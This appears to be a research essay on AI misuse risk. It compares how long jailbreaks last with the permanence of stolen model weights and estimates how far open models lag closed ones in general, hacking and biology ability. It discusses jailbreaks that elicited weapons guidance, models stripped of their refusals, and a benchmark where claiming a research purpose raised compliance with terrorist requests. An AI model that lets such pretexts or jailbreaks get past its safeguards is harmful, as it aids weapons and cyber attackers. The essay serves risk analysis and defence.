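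When the provider repairs a jailbreak, the attacker has to search for another, which leaves more failed attempts in the provider's logs. Repairs therefore make monitoring and bans more effective, as well as taking up the attacker's time.

### How long real jailbreaks last

No provider regularly publishes how long it takes to fix a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to publish such figures for each model, along with how many jailbreaks people find and how serious they are. For now, most of the evidence comes from individual cases.

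In the Fable 5 case, 18 days passed between the government's order and the end of the controls. Anthropic had a strong reason to hurry because its best product was offline. But some of that time went into reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, so training the classifier may have taken much less time. The case is a poor guide to how long a jailbreak stays usable, because users lost access to the model within about a day of Amazon's call.

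Other jailbreak reports have had no result that the reporter could see. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programs they have for reporting security flaws.

Google says that fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They suspect that fear of lawsuits also plays a part, since acknowledging a report creates a record that the company knew about the danger. Even companies that listen set their own repair timetables and don't promise to act.

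*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) collected harmless requests and jailbreak attempts from real users over ten months and tested how well detectors kept up. A detector trained once did poorly against newer jailbreaks, but universal jailbreaks changed slowly enough that a detector could keep up by continually retraining itself on what it had flagged. This is encouraging for providers that keep working on their safeguards, but it is weaker evidence about how detectors would do against a skilled attacker who deliberately invents something new.

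How long a jailbreak lasts also depends on who knows about it. If someone posts it online, the provider can see it too. Anthropic now has a team watching its main reporting channels around the clock, and OpenAI says it keeps running automated attacks on its models after release. If one careful person keeps a jailbreak secret, nobody will report it, so it lasts until the provider finds it through monitoring or its own testing. Published repair times, if they existed, would therefore probably understate how long jailbreaks last for the attackers who matter most.

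Some jailbreaks may be hard to fix even after the provider knows about them. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets reviewers rate a jailbreak as more severe if it exploits a fundamental ability of the model and would take a long time to patch. In such cases, the provider can block a wide range of requests, as Anthropic did in June, or leave the jailbreak open until it has a better fix.

Repairs most hinder people who depend on jailbreaks that others have found. When a public jailbreak stops working, they have to wait for the next one, which may not work for the question they want to ask. Experts who can find their own jailbreaks lose only hours or days.

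### Where permanence matters most

A stolen copy keeps working indefinitely, but its abilities may become less useful. Hacking depends on flaws in other people's software, which they can fix. If defenders scan their code with newer and better models, they will gradually remove the flaws that an older stolen model could find.

Fixes for known software flaws can take months to reach users. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, point out that a large fraction of real harm comes from flaws that are already public but that some users haven't patched. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long fixes for known flaws in Linux, the software at the core of Android, take to reach Android. Among 201 cases in which a fix eventually arrived, 39% took more than 30 days and 25% took more than 60. In the eight cases that the researchers could trace to users' devices,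 every fix took more than 60 days and half took more than 180.

Each patch also shows where the flaw was, so a thief whose stolen model can read patches and write exploits can use it to develop a new exploit. The thief's old exploits will lose value faster than the model's general ability to write new ones.

If a model can correctly explain how to make a virus more dangerous, that explanation will probably still be correct in ten years, because biology can't be patched the way software can. A plan that fails today because the laboratory work is too difficult might also succeed once the equipment is cheaper and simpler to operate.

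Suppose a stolen model's usefulness for hacking halves every year, while its usefulness in biology never declines. Ten years of owning it would then be worth about two years at full strength for hacking and the full ten for biology.

Defenses against disease are improving, though slowly. The Center for AI Safety reports that the heads of AI companies signed an open letter calling for checks on synthetic DNA orders, to stop people from making AI-designed bioweapons. It also mentions a new type of vaccine, developed with AI's help, that might protect against many variants within a family of viruses. These measures would reduce what a thief could do with the old knowledge in stolen weights, but only for the threats they cover.

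Skeptics are also right that someone who gets biology instructions from a jailbreak can keep them after the provider closes it or bans the account. But the jailbreaker can then no longer ask the model what to do when the instructions don't work, while a thief with the weights can keep asking new questions for years. If beginners can't spot a wrong answer, as Hong and colleagues suggest, a fixed set of answers may not help them much.

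### Sharing a stolen copy

Both jailbreaks and stolen weights can be passed to people who couldn't have obtained them on their own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that without good ways to report jailbreaks, some people who find them may sell them on a black market. But a jailbreak stops working sooner when it is shared, because each new user gives the provider another chance to notice it, whereas a stolen model keeps working however many people have it.

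If the thief publishes the files, a lone extremist needs only the hardware to run the model, and could probably pay someone else to run it instead. Access to an unrestricted model could spread from one small group to thousands of people in a few days.

*The inevitable emergence of black market LLM infrastructure*, a forum post, argues that illegal markets are bound to form around capable models once their weights are out, since nobody can revoke them. The post is about openly released models and is a forecast rather than evidence. In a market for stolen weights, any buyer could also make copies and resell them for less, so a thief who wants money would have to find a few buyers willing to pay a lot, or keep the weights and sell only the model's answers.

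Selling a stolen model's answers is easier to stop than selling its files, because the thief needs servers and customers, and the police can find both. If they shut the service down before anyone else gets the files, the customers lose access, much as they would after a ban. If the thief sells the files instead, buyers can run the model themselves, and shutting down the thief won't cut them off.

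A state that stole a model would have good reasons not to share it. A leak would reveal the theft, prompt the developer to improve its security and give the state's rivals the same advantage. It could also arm terrorists who might attack the state itself. So when a state steals a model, which is the case security experts worry about most, the model may never reach the people most likely to use it for mass murder.

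Thieves who want to keep a stolen model secret may not manage to. The US National Security Agency had good reason to protect its hacking tools, but a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained some and published them in 2017. Criminals used one in the WannaCry ransomware attack a few weeks later. The people who operate the machines running a stolen model could also copy it.

Suppose, again using an invented figure, that each holder of a stolen model has a 5% chance per year of losing control of it. With one holder, the chance of a leak within ten years is about 40%. If the thief sells copies and five groups end up with the model, the chance rises to about 92%, assuming the risks are independent. The thief can therefore limit the danger by keeping the model secret, but every sale makes a leak more likely, and a leak can't be undone.

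Insiders and criminal groups are less likely than a state to keep a stolen model to themselves, because an insider may want to make a political point and criminals may want quick money. A public leak would end the thief's exclusive advantage and at least let defenders study the model, as they can with an openly released one, but it would also let more people misuse it.

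## Do freely downloadable models make stolen weights redundant?

An attacker who wants a private, unmonitored and permanent copy of a capable model can download one, because developers regularly publish model weights and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Theft therefore adds only the difference in ability between the stolen model and the best one available for download. If open models catch up within months, stolen weights give an attacker only a short lead.

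### Models with the refusals already removed

The attacker may not have to do the retraining that removes refusals, because stripped versions of open models circulate on the same public sites as the originals and are just as easy to install. Tse and colleagues point out that a single modified copy can therefore reach many users. But they think the risk from the largest models is concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because those models take so much computing power and expertise to run. Hadley expects that barrier to fall once someone offers a stripped frontier-scale model as a hosted service from a permissive country.

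In 2026 Hadley's group, Tech Against Terrorism, ran a benchmark that gives some idea of what such models will do. The group graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on the group's list. Each request came in three versions, one stating a wish to cause harm, one giving no harmful purpose, and one claiming to come from a researcher. To judge whether an answer gave real help, the group compared it with the results of equivalent web searches.

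About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what the searches found. Nine models gave accurate, usable instructions on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Models complied with 17% of requests that admitted a harmful purpose, and with 42% of the same requests when they claimed to be for research. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection and planning operations.

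A model's safety depended more on who made it than on whether it was open or closed. Claude, a closed model from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The two models stripped of their safeguards complied with nearly every request, far more than any other model.

The benchmark is a better measure of models' willingness to help than of their ability. It tested only two stripped models and four closed ones, so it can't show how much worse a stripped open model's answers are than a stolen frontier model's would be. But it suggests that an ordinary open model and a false pretext are enough for much of what terrorist groups do. A thief would gain little on such tasks, so the difference in answer quality matters only for harder ones.

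### Estimates of the gap

Analysts usually estimate the gap by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score and counting the time between the two releases. For example, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave the open model Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 on its index of general ability. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model with a slightly higher score, had come out five months earlier.

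Kimi K2.6's score plausibly lay between 148 and 159, a range that includes the scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6. The lag of any one model is therefore only a rough figure, and averages over several models are more reliable. Edwards and Emberson (2026) used the same index to calculate such an average in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*.

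Other analysts chose different tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used its own set of evaluations. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's hacking index. The newest count, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), measured how many days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

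| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| | General ability, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability, best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
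| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the gap at about six months, near the middle of these estimates, and says it has stayed about that size for several years. According to Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated a longer estimate from Epoch AI of six months to a year. Zhang seems to be citing a study, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, of models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards. Such models are usually weaker than the best open ones, which may explain the longer lag.

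It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking than how large it is. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap had widened slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four. Results differ between public and private benchmarks, which is a reason to distrust the smallest figures, because developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not.

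### Is the gap different for dangerous abilities?

The risk of misuse depends on how far downloadable models lag in dangerous abilities, much more than on how far they lag in writing essays or solving school math problems. Most of the evidence on dangerous abilities concerns hacking, and it conflicts. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same general ability as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, but hacked about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. That is a lag of six months in general ability but only four in hacking. Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking, at six to seven months, than in general ability, at four.

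Timing may be part of the explanation. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate was not a forecast of how quickly open models would repeat those jumps.

The gap also depends on the task. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, but on a 32-step simulated attack it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. The testers couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was still well below the leading closed models. It reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28 or 29.

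GLM-5.3, released in August, came closer to matching Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios, it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of both. It trailed them on a test of developing exploits, which is closer to what an attacker needs. Stealing Fable 5 might therefore add nothing for an attacker who only uses GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but a lot for one who needs complete attacks.

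The evidence in biology is older and more limited. Zhang notes that in August 2025, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below its closed model o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI had released o3 about four months earlier, so open models were then at most a few months behind on that test. Closed models have improved considerably in biology since then, and the 2026 estimates above don't show whether open models have kept up.

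### Months at most

The skeptical argument is strongest where an open model can already do the job. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 per attack. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A criminal with that model would gain little from stealing a better one to attack the same kind of target.

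Open models are also easier to run than stolen ones, since legitimate companies sell access to them. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. The extra runs help a great deal unless the model always gets stuck at the same step.

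A stolen model's lead over open models is also temporary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophic attack would be 4% a year if everyone had an unrestricted model of a certain ability. A thief who publishes such a model six months before an equally good open one appears adds about 2 percentage points to the total risk. If the thief keeps the model private, and the people who can use it account for only a twentieth of the danger, the theft adds 0.1 points.

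This calculation makes theft look less serious. A stolen copy works forever, but it adds risk only until attackers can download an equally good model. The exception is a state that can steal each new model as it appears, because it would always be about six months ahead of the downloadable ones.

### What a few months can contain

A lead of a given number of months is a bigger advantage when AI improves faster. In the first months of 2026, the average gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), 16 points above GPT-5.5's score in April. If the index's scale stayed the same, closed models improved by twice the earlier gap in six and a half months.

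In the Zero Energy test, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never broke into the simulated network, while GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded every time. The four months between them are at the short end of the estimates for how far open models lag in hacking. Even a lag of a few months can therefore mean a large difference in ability, and a thief with a copy of Astra could attack well-built networks for months while users of open models still failed.

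Defenders need those months to prepare. According to AISI, people with access to the best closed models can use the gap to act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic gave defenders this time when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted organizations in April. Fasano and colleagues report that these organizations found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview at the start, they could have looked for the same flaws at the same time, before anyone had fixed them.

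Even an undisturbed head start may be too short. Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious software flaws that became public in October, which some people called "Black October". Incident responders were strained, though Lambert takes the extra effort as a sign that the system was working. He expects the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. A disclosed flaw isn't an attack, but defenders were clearly still far from finished when open models began to catch up.

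Defenders can use open models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics within a week as ransomware crews can. Even if Delangue is right about open models, a secretly stolen model doesn't help defenders, because they can't use or study it.

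Alexander relies on the same delay. He argues that if companies make their closed models safe, people will have about six months to prepare with the help of those models before dangerous open ones appear. He was writing about AI systems acting against people, but the point also applies to misuse. The argument depends on nobody stealing the closed models in the meantime.

The lead could also be longer than estimated, because nearly all the estimates are measured from a closed model's release. A thief inside the developer's network could take the model before then. If the developer finished it two months before release, a six-month lead would become eight months. The thief would also have the model before outside defenders had any access to it.

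The skeptic also has to assume that developers will keep publishing models as good as the stolen one. Axios reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, and at first gave access only to selected security partners. Alexander doubts that open release can last. If governments ban it, anyone who already holds a stolen model might stay ahead for years. Developers could also keep publishing models but filter out dangerous biology. An open model might then match the stolen one on every general test and still not replace it.

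### Small steps that add up

A release or a theft can look harmless because the comparison is always with the latest alternative. Four open models on Epoch AI's index show how this works:

| Model | Released | Score | Gain over the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 1, 2025 | 146.5 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 7, 2026 | 149.9 | 1.7 |
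| Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | 151.6 | 1.7 |

Each developer could have said that its model added less than two points to what people could already download. Together, the last three models added about five points in under five months, more than half the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are uncertain enough that any one of these increases might not be real, which makes each even easier to dismiss.

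Marginal risk is still the right measure of what one theft changes, but it is a poor guide to how much total risk is acceptable. The reasoning can even become circular if a closed developer argues that theft matters little because open models will soon be as good, while an open developer argues that its release adds little because attackers can already jailbreak closed models. Each can be right that its own contribution is small while attackers gain access to much more dangerous models.

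A developer can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do at the start of 2025. The comparison with today's open models would show how much risk a theft adds now, and the comparison with the fixed baseline would show how much the danger has grown since then. If it has grown a lot, the prospect of an equally capable open model within months is a reason to prepare faster, but only a weak reason to protect the weights less.
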